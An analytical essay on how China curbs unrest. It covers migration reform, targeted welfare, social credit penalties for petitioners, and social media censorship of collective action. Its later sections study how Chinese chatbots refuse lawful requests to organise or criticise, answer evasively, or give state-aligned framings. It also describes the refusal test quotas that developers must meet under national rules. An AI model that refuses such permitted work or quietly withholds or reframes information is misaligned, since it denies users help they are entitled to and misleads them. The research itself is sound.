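A change in China's migration rules reduced unrest without any payment to protesters. Under the household registration system, or hukou, people can use public services such as schools and social security only where they are registered. Many cities welcomed migrants as workers but made it very hard for them to transfer their registration, so the average migrant left after five to seven years. In July 2014 the central government told cities with fewer than 3 million urban residents to make transfers much easier and required larger cities to keep their strict limits.

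Lai and Qiu (2024), in *From Settlement to Stability*, compare how labour unrest changed between 2011 and 2019 in cities above and below the 3 million population threshold. Unrest had followed similar trends in the two groups before the reform, and there was no sign that officials had adjusted population figures to put their cities on a particular side. The reform reduced unrest by about 1.4 incidents a year per million working-age people, or 42% of the average in places it did not cover.

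The reform gave migrants something valuable that they had lacked, but redress may not explain the fall in unrest. Lai and Qiu found no immediate improvement in migrants' employment, wages or access to social security, and no sign of tighter control by local governments. They did find that more migrants stayed, and they estimate that stronger intentions to settle account for up to 27% of the fall in unrest. They interpret this to mean that people who hope to settle in a city depend more on its government and therefore behave more obediently.

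If they are right, part of the fall happened because a smaller share of aggrieved people spoke up, while there were as many grievances about pay as before. A kinder interpretation is that the prospect of a permanent home and a local school place gave settled workers less to be angry about. The data fit both interpretations. The 27% estimate also assumes that a migrant's decision to stay has the same effect on unrest everywhere, and it leaves most of the fall unexplained.

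### Who gets dibao

Dibao, the benefit in the county experiment, is a good test of where help goes because there is not enough of it, so someone has to decide which poor households come first. A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that only 20–30% of entitled households received it.

Jennifer Pan, a co-author of the experiment, studied those decisions in her dissertation, *Buying Inertia* (2015), and her book, *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020). In 2012 and 2013 she interviewed dozens of officials, applicants and recipients and surveyed 100 neighbourhoods, according to the Lokmat Times. Local officials had come to use a poverty-relief programme partly to keep order. Pan found that they gave priority to "targeted populations", the official term for people the state regards as likely troublemakers, such as former prisoners.

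Pan calls this "repressive assistance". The payments give officials a reason to see the recipient often, so they can watch him more easily, and make him dependent on the people watching him. In the chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, she tests whether this works using a nationally representative survey and news announcements about dibao. She found that the payments may not reduce protest and similar activity among the targeted people on average, though they do deter some specific activities. The money may still do a released prisoner a lot of good, especially if no one will employ him, and paying him might even be a sensible way to prevent crime, but an equally poor neighbour with a clean record has to wait.

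Some of those neighbours protest. In *Triggering Backlash*, another chapter, Pan reports that neighbourhoods where targeted people received dibao had more disputes over who should get it. Residents whom officials had turned away were more likely to protest and to bargain for the benefit. She also identified real protests from social media posts using deep learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from large amounts of data. Cities that gave more dibao to targeted people had more protests about welfare, although these stayed small and local.

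The comparison between cities can't show on its own which came first. A city with a history of conflict may have both more people on its watch lists and more protests, regardless of how it uses dibao. The neighbourhood survey makes Pan's explanation more convincing, because the people protesting were the ones officials had passed over. If she is right, a policy meant to prevent unrest produced some of it and lowered people's opinion of the government's competence.

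Officials also take need into account. Gustafsson and Ding (2021), in *Comparing Receipt of Social Assistance in Urban and Rural China*, used household data from seven provinces and found that households were more likely to receive dibao if they had more elderly members, more adults out of work or a head in poor health. Party membership also helped in rural areas, although claiming it did little for the fictional man in the experiment. The difference may be that village officials know which of their neighbours are party members, while anyone can claim membership on a website.

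The earlier example of the district with 1,000 aggrieved people can show why officials help those who threaten unrest. Suppose that 100 of them belong to an organised group and 55 of those protest, while only 45 of the other 900 do. The total is still 100 incidents, and the official can still afford to settle 100 grievances. Settling the organised group's grievances would reduce the count to 45, while settling 100 of the others would reduce it only to 95. Threatening the protesters would still bring the count down to 20 if it worked as well as before, but an organised group may be harder to frighten, which would give the official good reason to settle its grievances instead. Better information could change his choice again. Xu Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance lets governments replace costly concessions to everyone with repression aimed at particular people.

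An official who watches only the count will therefore help the organised group first, even if the poorest households are all among the other 900. They may well be, because people who are ill, old or isolated find it hardest to organise. In the county experiment, the man's circumstances were the same in every version of the letter, but he was 10 percentage points more likely to get a reply when he mentioned that he might act with others.

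## Social credit schemes and the penalties for complaining

In the county experiment, complaints that hinted at group action were more likely to get a reply. Some Chinese cities have tried to penalise such complaints by taking points off the resident's personal "social credit" score. Social credit is China's set of blacklists, company records and local point schemes that reward compliance with rules or penalise breaches. It is less unified and less automated than its reputation abroad suggests, but a few local rules specifically targeted people who petition.

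### Blacklists, company records and scores

Social credit began as economic policy. According to Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* (2019), a 2006 central government document focused on loans, taxes, contracts and product quality. A 2014 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, was much broader. In *Social Credit System in China*, Kuo (2024) describes the plan's goal as a harmonious socialist society whose members are proud of being honest.

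The most forceful part of the social credit system is the courts' blacklist of people who can obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but refuse. People on the list are barred from planes, high-speed trains and luxury hotels, and their children are barred from expensive private schools. By the end of 2018, the list had blocked 17 million air ticket purchases. Some courts show debtors' photographs on buses or have telephone companies play a message telling callers that the person they are ringing is a defaulter.

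Each company has an 18-digit code, and anyone can look up its registration, penalties and court judgments on a government website, Credit China. The best-known private score, Zhima Credit (also called Sesame Credit), is an optional service from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. It works much like a loyalty programme. For example, customers with high scores can rent bicycles without a deposit.

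Only the local schemes give residents a government score, and few cities have one. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief on research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts 19 such cities out of about 330.

Many people outside China believe that an AI system computes one number for every citizen. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, says that such a score was never part of the plan. The idea persists in academic work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites the social credit system as an example of mass-surveillance AI used for "behavioral scoring", though only in passing, and it is not one of the six systems the paper studies. Kuo found that most schemes do little more than add and subtract. Suzhou is an exception, having worked with Ant on a more elaborate formula.

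The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes the work of Yang Qiuyun, who collects information for a village scheme in Rongcheng, a city on the coast of Shandong province. She walks around with a pen and paper, noting that one man spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop (two points) and another donated a television (30 points). She adds up the points on an old calculator at the end of the month, and the work leaves her no time to farm.

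### How Rongcheng kept score

Rongcheng's officials could learn from an earlier failure in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province. In 2010 Suining began taking points from residents for minor traffic offences and for "illegally" petitioning higher authorities. People with high scores got faster promotion and places at top schools. Residents and state media attacked the scheme as arbitrary, and one state newspaper compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation. The county dropped the scheme (Mistreanu, 2018, *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*).

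Rongcheng gave each adult 1,000 points and said it would change a score only based on official documents. Residents gained points by volunteering, giving blood or reporting counterfeit goods, and lost them by evading tax, breaking contracts or ignoring family planning rules. Under the 2016 rules, a score above 1,050 earned the top grade, AAA. Scores from 960 to 1,029 earned some form of A, 850 to 959 a B, 600 to 849 a C, and anything lower a D. Residents with an AAA got a heating discount and better terms on bank loans, while those with a C or D lost subsidies and had trouble getting loans or government work. About 90% of residents had an A when Mistreanu visited.

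In July 2018 the city added detailed rules for petitioners. Anyone who pleaded a case near the site of a big government meeting would lose 50 points. Petitioning in a "sensitive area" of Beijing meant an automatic D, as did making trouble or getting "used by the internet and foreign media". The city had some reason to be nervous, since in 2012 a villager whom officials had stopped from petitioning set off a home-made bomb in a local government building, killing himself and wounding six people. But the rules also covered peaceful petitioners. A man named Gao had sent more than 1,000 online letters asking for help with his mother's two-decade-old medical dispute. The city classed 95 of them as repeated complaints made "in spite" and took 10 points for each, 950 in all. A resident with 1,000 points would fall to a D after 41 such letters.

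Liu and Rona-Tas found the same emphasis in the 2019 rules of a model city they call Meritown, which look much like Rongcheng's. Of its 389 rules, 71 covered offences serious enough to lower a resident's grade at once. Political offences were the largest group, at 25% of the 71, and two-thirds of those involved petitioning, which is legal in China. At least ten local governments have put penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*.

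Neighbourhoods could add their own penalties to the city's. First Morning Light, a Rongcheng development of 5,100 families, introduced penalties for defaming people online and for illegally spreading religion.

### One resident's year

The table shows how these rules could combine for an invented resident, Ms Lin. Her brother is mistreating their elderly mother, and the local office that should step in does nothing. The table uses Rongcheng's grades and petition penalties, and Meritown's rate for volunteering (two points for ten hours).

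| Month | Event | Points | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starts the year | | 1,000 | A |
| February | Gets a traffic ticket | −5 | 995 | A− |
| June | Completes 100 hours of volunteering | +20 | 1,015 | A+ |
| July | Wins an award from a city department | +5 | 1,020 | A+ |
| September | Sends seven repeat complaints about the office | −70 | 950 | B |
| October | Petitions near a big government meeting | −50 | 900 | B |
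| November | Petitions in a "sensitive area" of Beijing | | | D |

In Meritown, the penalty for abusing a family member is 50 points. If officials ever record what the brother did, his score will fall from 1,000 to 950. His sister's score is also 950 in September, despite her volunteering and her award. By October she has lost 120 points for complaining about what he did, more than twice the penalty for the abuse. She would have to volunteer for 600 hours, or 15 full working weeks, to earn those points back. The trip to Beijing then puts her on D whatever her score.

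The comparison omits that the police might also arrest the brother, and that Ms Lin's first complaint through the official procedure carries no penalty. It matters who decides whether a later complaint is spiteful, because it could be the office she is complaining about.

Deducting points costs a local government far less than intercepting petitioners in Beijing. It can reduce the share of aggrieved people who speak up, but it does not resolve their grievances. It can deter only people who know about the score and need a good one. Few of the people a South China Morning Post reporter met on Rongcheng's streets had heard of it, and one taxi driver dismissed it as propaganda. Public employees took it seriously because permanent jobs at public institutions required an A. The rules and Gao's case show what the city wanted to discourage, but they are not evidence that petitioning fell.

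### The problems the schemes were meant to solve

Defenders of social credit can point to real problems. Chinese consumers had lived through food-safety scandals and constant scams, and courts often could not enforce civil judgments. A worker who wins a case over unpaid wages gets nothing if the employer ignores the ruling, so a blacklist that makes the employer pay is a form of redress. Most of the conduct the system punishes was already illegal. Kuo cites a study of agreements between central agencies to penalise each other's offenders. It found that 214 of the 226 kinds of conduct listed were breaches of law.

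Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law at Leiden University, told Mistreanu that social credit serves the regime's stability, but partly by "addressing legitimate concerns". In Rongcheng, Mistreanu saw drivers stop for pedestrians at crossings, which she had never seen in another Chinese city. One driver said people stopped at first because they feared losing points, and then got used to it.

A blacklist enforces whatever the courts decide, including bad decisions about speech, which weakens this defence. The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case after publishing an article that accused a man of extortion. He mistakenly paid the fine into the wrong account, and learned he was on the blacklist when he tried to book a flight. He paid again but could not get his name removed. *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (Wang, 2017) describes a lawyer who could not buy a plane ticket because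 a court thought his apology "insincere", partly for being dated 1 April.

Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a party interested only in solving these problems would need a working civil society and the rule of law, not social credit. She is probably right in the long run, but that does little to help a creditor in a country that has neither.

### Whether the public approves

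Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users between February and April 2018. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among older people and among richer, better-educated city dwellers, who had the most to gain from the systems' perks. In Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (2019), Kostka adds that 76% saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem.

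It is less clear what they were approving of, because most respondents probably took "social credit" to mean an app that saved them from paying a deposit. More than 80% used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, but only 7% knew that they were part of a local government one. Even in places with a government pilot, only 11% knew that it covered them.

Some respondents may also have hidden their views. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes a study that used list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. It found that direct questions overstate support for the Communist Party by up to 28.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from Kostka's figure would still leave about half in favour, and people may be franker about social credit than about the party. Kostka's interviews also pointed to real approval.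 The evidence from students is less clear. In *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) surveyed students at three Chinese universities between December 2018 and April 2019, and warned against drawing easy conclusions about broad approval.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether approval of social credit depends on not knowing about its repressive uses. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three elite universities, randomly assigned to four groups. One group read about social credit keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, a third read about both, and a control group read neither.

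Learning about repression lowered support by 12%, or roughly 0.9 points given average support of 7.5 out of 10. Learning about order did not raise support, perhaps because the students had heard that argument many times. The drop from learning about repression was larger among students who got their news only from state media. This fits what the researchers found in 646 state media reports on social credit. Only 2.8% were at all negative, and a single sentence in one of them mentioned political repression.

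Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the information caused the drop in support, at least among elite students answering immediately afterwards. But support remained well above the midpoint. Most students who learned that the system could punish critics seem to have disliked this without turning against the system as a whole.

### New limits from Beijing

The central government had encouraged local scores. Criteria from 2019 for choosing "model" cities, posted on the government website Credit Yichang, gave a city 1.5 points if more than half of its registered residents had a personal score, and more points for wider coverage. But in July that year the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that leads social credit work, said that cities could use personal scores only to give rewards, not to punish people or limit their legal rights. In late 2020 the State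 Council issued measures against official abuse of the system, which Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* translated. MERICS found that by 2022 cities had either ended the point schemes that went beyond the law or made them voluntary.

China had no national social credit law as of March 2025 and does not appear to have passed one since. In November 2022 several agencies published a draft, which Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) called a trial balloon. Kuo notes that the draft still did not clearly define social credit, although 20 provincial governments had already passed laws of their own. In March 2025 the party leadership and the State Council issued 23 guidelines, which called for more sharing of credit records and for penalties with a basis in law.

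Rongcheng rewrote its rules in 2021, cutting the number of ways to lose points from several hundred to 70. It limited them to breaches of law and clear official findings, and let residents opt out of being scored. Residents no longer lose points just for posting negative information online, but anyone the authorities blacklist for seriously disrupting "order" online still drops to a D rating.

Rongcheng also banned penalties based on the score, but its advertisements for teachers in 2022 and community workers in 2023 required at least a B. A criminal record still results in a D. Courts elsewhere in China have convicted many petitioners of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", and a Rongcheng petitioner with that conviction could not apply for those jobs.

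## Censorship of collective action, on social media and in language models

Rongcheng's rules punished people for complaining in the wrong way. In the early 2010s, China's social media censors left much harsh criticism online but deleted posts about people acting together, even posts that praised the government. Since 2023, China has also required AI developers to keep their chatbots from threatening social stability. Researchers have found a similar pattern in the requests that Chinese language models refuse, though the models also refuse many requests for the kind of criticism that the censors allowed.

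### Collecting posts before the censors reached them

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied what Chinese censors delete by collecting posts before the censors removed them. This was possible because the censors read posts by hand and often needed most of a day to remove them. The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. Deletions were easy to recognise because the sites put up notices, some showing Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's cartoon officers.

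The researchers collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors removed roughly 13% of all posts. The researchers had ranked the topics by political sensitivity beforehand, but removal rates varied surprisingly little with the ranking. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16–17% of posts on the others.

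The events behind the posts predicted much more. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers traced each of 87 bursts to a real event. They looked for collective-action potential, a message's capacity to help people organise or act together, whatever opinion it expresses. They judged the event rather than the message, as they believed the censors did, because it is easier to tell what a post is about than what it might cause. An event counted if it involved a protest or an organised crowd offline, people who had organised such action before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests.

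They then compared the share of posts removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share removed during bursts was 27 percentage points higher for events with collective-action potential, but 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. During the collective-action events, censors removed both supportive and critical posts. The censors also targeted pornography and criticism of themselves.

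Some of the most heavily censored events were unrelated to opposition to the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang rushed to buy salt because of a false rumour that the iodine in it would protect them from radiation, and censors deleted posts about the rush. They also deleted posts on a local website in support of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner. The central government backed Chen, but he had a record of organising people.

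### Writing posts to test the censors

Many sites hold some posts for review before publishing them, and the 2011 data omitted any that never appeared because the software could not detect them. King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote their own posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013, assigning the types of post to accounts at random.

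The main comparison used twelve events in the news at the time. Four had collective-action potential, including a protest by villagers in Fujian after officials took their farmland for a golf course. The other eight included a rental tax and fines for driving through yellow lights, and had no such potential. For every event, the team wrote both posts supporting the government and posts criticising it.

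Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticising the government made no clear difference for 11 of the 12 events, even in posts that named Chinese leaders. Because posts were randomly assigned to accounts, these results are better evidence than the 2011 data that a post's subject caused its removal.

The researchers also set up a social media site, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users and offered many kinds of automatic filter. Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment held at least some posts for automatic review, mostly by matching keywords, but the filters barely distinguished posts about protests from posts about taxes. If anything, they held more of the posts that supported the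 government. Human censors corrected the results afterwards.

Government-run sites held far more posts for review than private sites did, although both had the same instructions. King and colleagues think the government sites were more cautious because their employees had more to fear from a mistake. A government employee who lets through a post that leads to a protest can lose their job immediately, whereas a private company wants to publish as much as possible because posts attract users.

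### Why a ruler might tolerate critics

Central leaders depend on local officials for information, and local officials hide bad news, as those in J. Prefecture did. Criticism that stays online can reach central leaders without going through those officials. The leaders can then replace an incompetent mayor before people become angry enough to protest.

Coordination among citizens is more dangerous to a government than criticism. Joining a protest of twenty thousand people is much safer than joining one of twenty, so each person's decision depends on how many others they expect to join. Preference falsification keeps those expectations low, because when people hide their discontent, no one can see how many others share it. News that a crowd has gathered raises those expectations, even if the writer disapproves of the crowd. This would explain why censors delete posts about a protest even when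 the posts support the government.

A government that follows this policy reduces the share of aggrieved people who protest, while still keeping track of how many people are aggrieved. The policy is cleverer than punishing every complaint, but it does not redress people's grievances.

*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) qualifies the finding by pointing out that many of the 2011 posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked the public for critical comments on its proposals. Censors have little reason to delete criticism that the government requested, so the data may make them look more tolerant of unsolicited criticism than they were. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship orders, Gueorguiev and Malesky argue for a more conservative version of the original claim. Their objection applies less to the 2013 experiment, because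 the researchers chose the events and wrote the criticism themselves, although the government may also have wanted comments on some of the policies involved. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the collective-action account is strong, but argues that it can't explain every kind of censorship decision.

Both studies measured what happened to posts, not to the people who wrote them. The police might still visit a critic whose post stayed online, and people who expected a visit may have written nothing. The data also end in July 2013, so they are weak evidence about what Chinese censors tolerate now.

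Censors outside China also pay special attention to mobilisation. Florida State University's *Research Spotlight* describes an experiment in Russia in which private media firms censored advertisements that called for political collective action.

### Social stability as a product specification

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued interim measures for generative AI. As Ball and Hackemann (2026) summarise them in *Position*, the political content rules require a model's output to align with "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or threatens national unity, government authority or social stability.

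To train a model to protect "social stability", an engineer needs examples of what to block and a way to tell when the model has blocked enough. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, supplies both. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of core socialist values, including harm to social stability. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

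Developers then have to meet these minimum requirements:

| Material | Sample to check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
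| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | no more than 5% refused |

The developers write the question banks themselves, and in practice they may need far more questions than the standard's minimum. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for the model to refuse. About half of those prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

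The last row of the table shows that the regulator does not want chatbots to refuse everything. But the questions a model should answer are mainly about subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and national heroes, and personal matters such as age, occupation and health. A request for help criticising a pension reform doesn't clearly fit any of these subjects. If the developer leaves such requests out of the question bank, the model can refuse them without lowering its score.

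### Guangzhou, Lyon and Riverton

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared nine Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, especially on subjects sensitive in China, and Pan and Xu attribute the difference to the 2023 measures and their enforcement. However, a model that is cautious about everything could also have a high refusal rate.

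Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed an experiment to separate caution from politics. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policies. A request about the minimum wage, for example, was set in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. The three versions differed only in the cities and the word for the government.

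Half of the requests asked for help organising other people for a peaceful, lawful petition, strike, boycott, sit-in, demonstration or public meeting. The other half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. Within each half, equal numbers of requests supported and opposed the government's policy. Liu and colleagues submitted all of them in English to ten models. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and the other two were small models that anyone can download.

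| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about China than one about another country. Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked to help with a lawful petition in Canada, but it declined and suggested official channels when the request involved Chinese cities.

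The next table gives the Chinese models' refusals by what the citizen wanted to do and which side he was on.

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help to organise others raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, and asking for help to oppose the government raised it by 15. The models therefore refused to help with a peaceful rally for the government more often than with a lone person's criticism of it. These figures combine requests about China with requests about other places. Since the models refused 86% of all requests about China, they probably refused well over 53.7% of requests to organise support for the Chinese government.

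A general tendency to refuse requests about organising explains little of this. Liu and colleagues also included non-political requests, such as help with a charity book drive for a public library. For these, the Chinese models' refusal rate was only 8 percentage points higher when the user wanted to recruit volunteers than when the user planned to work alone.

They repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The effect of organising others was almost the same, at 29 points, but the gap between China and other countries fell to roughly 20 points, partly because the models refused less openly. In 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English, they sent the user to official channels, gave heavily qualified advice or otherwise avoided helping without saying no. A test that only counted refusals would miss those answers.

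### Refusing criticism that a model can tell is harmless

King and colleagues found that ordinary criticism mostly survived on social media. The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests from people who opposed a government policy and wanted to research and write about it on their own. These people were not trying to organise anyone, so a censor concerned only with collective action would have had no reason to stop them.

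Failure to tell criticism from mobilisation is unlikely to explain such a high refusal rate. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same requests in Chinese and asked only how much potential for collective action each one had. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classed 95.2% of the critical requests from people working alone as non-mobilising. Doubao refused to classify 62 of the 432 items, all of them political requests to organise people in China. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal figure comes from English requests and the classification figure from Chinese ones.

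Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is one-sided liability. The regulator may penalize a developer whose model produces forbidden content, but refusing a harmless request only annoys a user.

A simple calculation shows how far this can push a developer. Let p be the probability that the regulator would object to an answer. Suppose a needless refusal costs the developer 1 and a forbidden answer costs L. Answering has an expected cost of pL, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. The developer does better by refusing whenever

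p > 1 / (1 + L)

If refusing an acceptable request is as bad for the developer as answering a forbidden one, the model should refuse only requests that are more likely than not to be forbidden. If answering a forbidden request is 99 times as bad, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. A developer could then be 95% sure that a critical essay was acceptable and still want the model to refuse to help with it.

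Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the difference between government and private websites in 2013, when the sites that faced harsher penalties for missing a post held back more posts. It also suggests that the regulator could discourage needless refusals by requiring developers to include lawful criticism among the questions a model should answer, so that these refusals would be penalized too. This would be similar to adding the penalty w for unresolved grievances to a local official's score, and it would work only if the regulator wanted that criticism.

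Liu and colleagues argue that a model which refuses to help with harmless criticism still restricts speech, but deprives the government of the information it gained when censors tolerated such criticism. This is true of criticism that people would have published with the model's help. But the company that runs the chatbot still receives their requests, and the authorities could in principle learn from them what people had wanted to say, even though other citizens would not see it.

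### From refusal to reframing

A chatbot can also answer a question while leaving out the sensitive part. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested for this in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times's archive of censored articles and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each. It gave no reply on 12. On another 72, about one topic in nine, the reasoning dealt with the subject but the final answer contained none of the key words from the question. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

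Among the censored topics, suppression was strongest on those concerning politics, history and the legal system, a group that included citizens' grievances. The researchers found none on environmental and rural issues or on technology. To see what was missing more generally, they gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared that model's answer with R1's. R1 tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. The comparison can't detect anything that both models would omit, so it probably understates the suppression.

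*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese and two foreign models that can describe pictures. The study used 200 images related to politically sensitive subjects and collected 21,708 responses. It counted both refusals and "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the government's official account. One response, for example, described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade that conveyed national pride.

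The researchers followed four successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba:

| Qwen model | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Users who get a refusal know that the model has withheld something and can look elsewhere, but a state-aligned answer, such as a description of a splendid parade, gives them no such warning. An automated search for typical refusal phrases also missed most of these answers, finding under 5% of them compared with 73% of the refusals.

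The trend comes from one company's models, which also differed in size and design. The newer models' answers were about four times as long, which left more room for an official line. Other AI models labelled the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared those labels with the labels of three human experts on 200 answers, the AI models had caught fewer than half of the cases that most of the experts identified. The experts themselves often disagreed about framing. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table, and the estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply.

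### Training data, caution or regulation

A model could learn to behave in these ways without anyone intending it, because Chinese text on the internet has already been censored and much of it comes from state media. Liu and colleagues cite *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Hannah Waight and others, 2026), which found that state-controlled media appears in training data and can make a model's answers more favourable to the leaders and institutions the media promotes.

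The evidence on framing fits this explanation well. Yang and colleagues found state-aligned framing in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones. The rate was higher for Chinese prompts in all nine models. In the two foreign models it rose from 1.6% to 6.4%, though Chinese regulators had no role in their training. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

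Yang and colleagues argue that their data still point to deliberate alignment with the state. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was 12.5 percentage points on sensitive images but only 3.2 on politically harmless ones. A general difference in training or ability should affect both. But censorship and state media distort the available text most on these sensitive subjects, so biased training data could produce the same pattern. The effect was also smaller when measured with the second AI judge, and could have been due to chance.

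Results on Taiwan are even harder to interpret. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about the island's status to 17 models in Chinese and English. Several Western models did worse in Chinese, which Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, links to their training data. But DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko infers that its developers wanted to spread Beijing's position abroad, though ten questions are too few to support a claim about intentions.

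Training data explains the refusals much less well. State media praises the government, so a model that had only learned from it should agree to help with a pro-government rally. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning covered subjects that its answers avoided, so the model had the information. Ball and Hackemann also report that *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which seems to be the work of a filter added on top of the model.

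General caution accounts for part of the pattern. The Chinese models refused 24% of requests about foreign countries, while the American models refused none, so they seem more likely to refuse political requests whatever the country. Liu and colleagues also found that the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones. But with only eight models, a difference that large could easily arise by chance, and it vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. General caution can't explain, however, why changing Lyon to Guangzhou more than tripled the refusal rate.

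The American models also refused requests about China (23% of them), but almost none about other places. One possible reason is the risk to the user, since organising a strike is far more dangerous in Guangzhou than in Lyon. If so, the same risk could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals. But the American models hardly ever refused to help people working alone. They also distinguished more sharply between opposition to the government and support for it. The study's estimates imply that they refused about 22% of requests to mobilise against the government and 8% of requests to mobilise for it, while the Chinese models refused more than half of each kind.

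The Chinese models were therefore probably trained or filtered to avoid Chinese politics, especially collective action. The experiment can't show that the 2023 measures were the reason, because Chinese and American developers differ in many other ways. But the measures give Chinese developers an obvious motive for such training or filtering, and the standard sets out how to do it.

### The same tools for safety and censorship

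Developers everywhere use the same procedure to teach models to refuse requests. They choose what goes into the training data, reward some answers over others, and add instructions or filters to the finished product. Ball and Hackemann argue that each of these methods works as well for keeping a model from discussing a massacre as for keeping it from explaining how to build a bomb. Researchers who make the methods more reliable also make them more useful to a censor. Most of this research falls under "alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and the argument depends on whose intentions the systems follow.

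Private companies can also use these methods. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new instructions that users could not see.

Ball and Hackemann discuss the objection that a government bent on censorship doesn't need alignment, because it can simply ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban also deprives the country of the model's other uses. With refusal training, a government can let people use a chatbot for homework and software while preventing it from helping with petitions, so a government that would hesitate to give up AI altogether may be quite willing to censor it this way.

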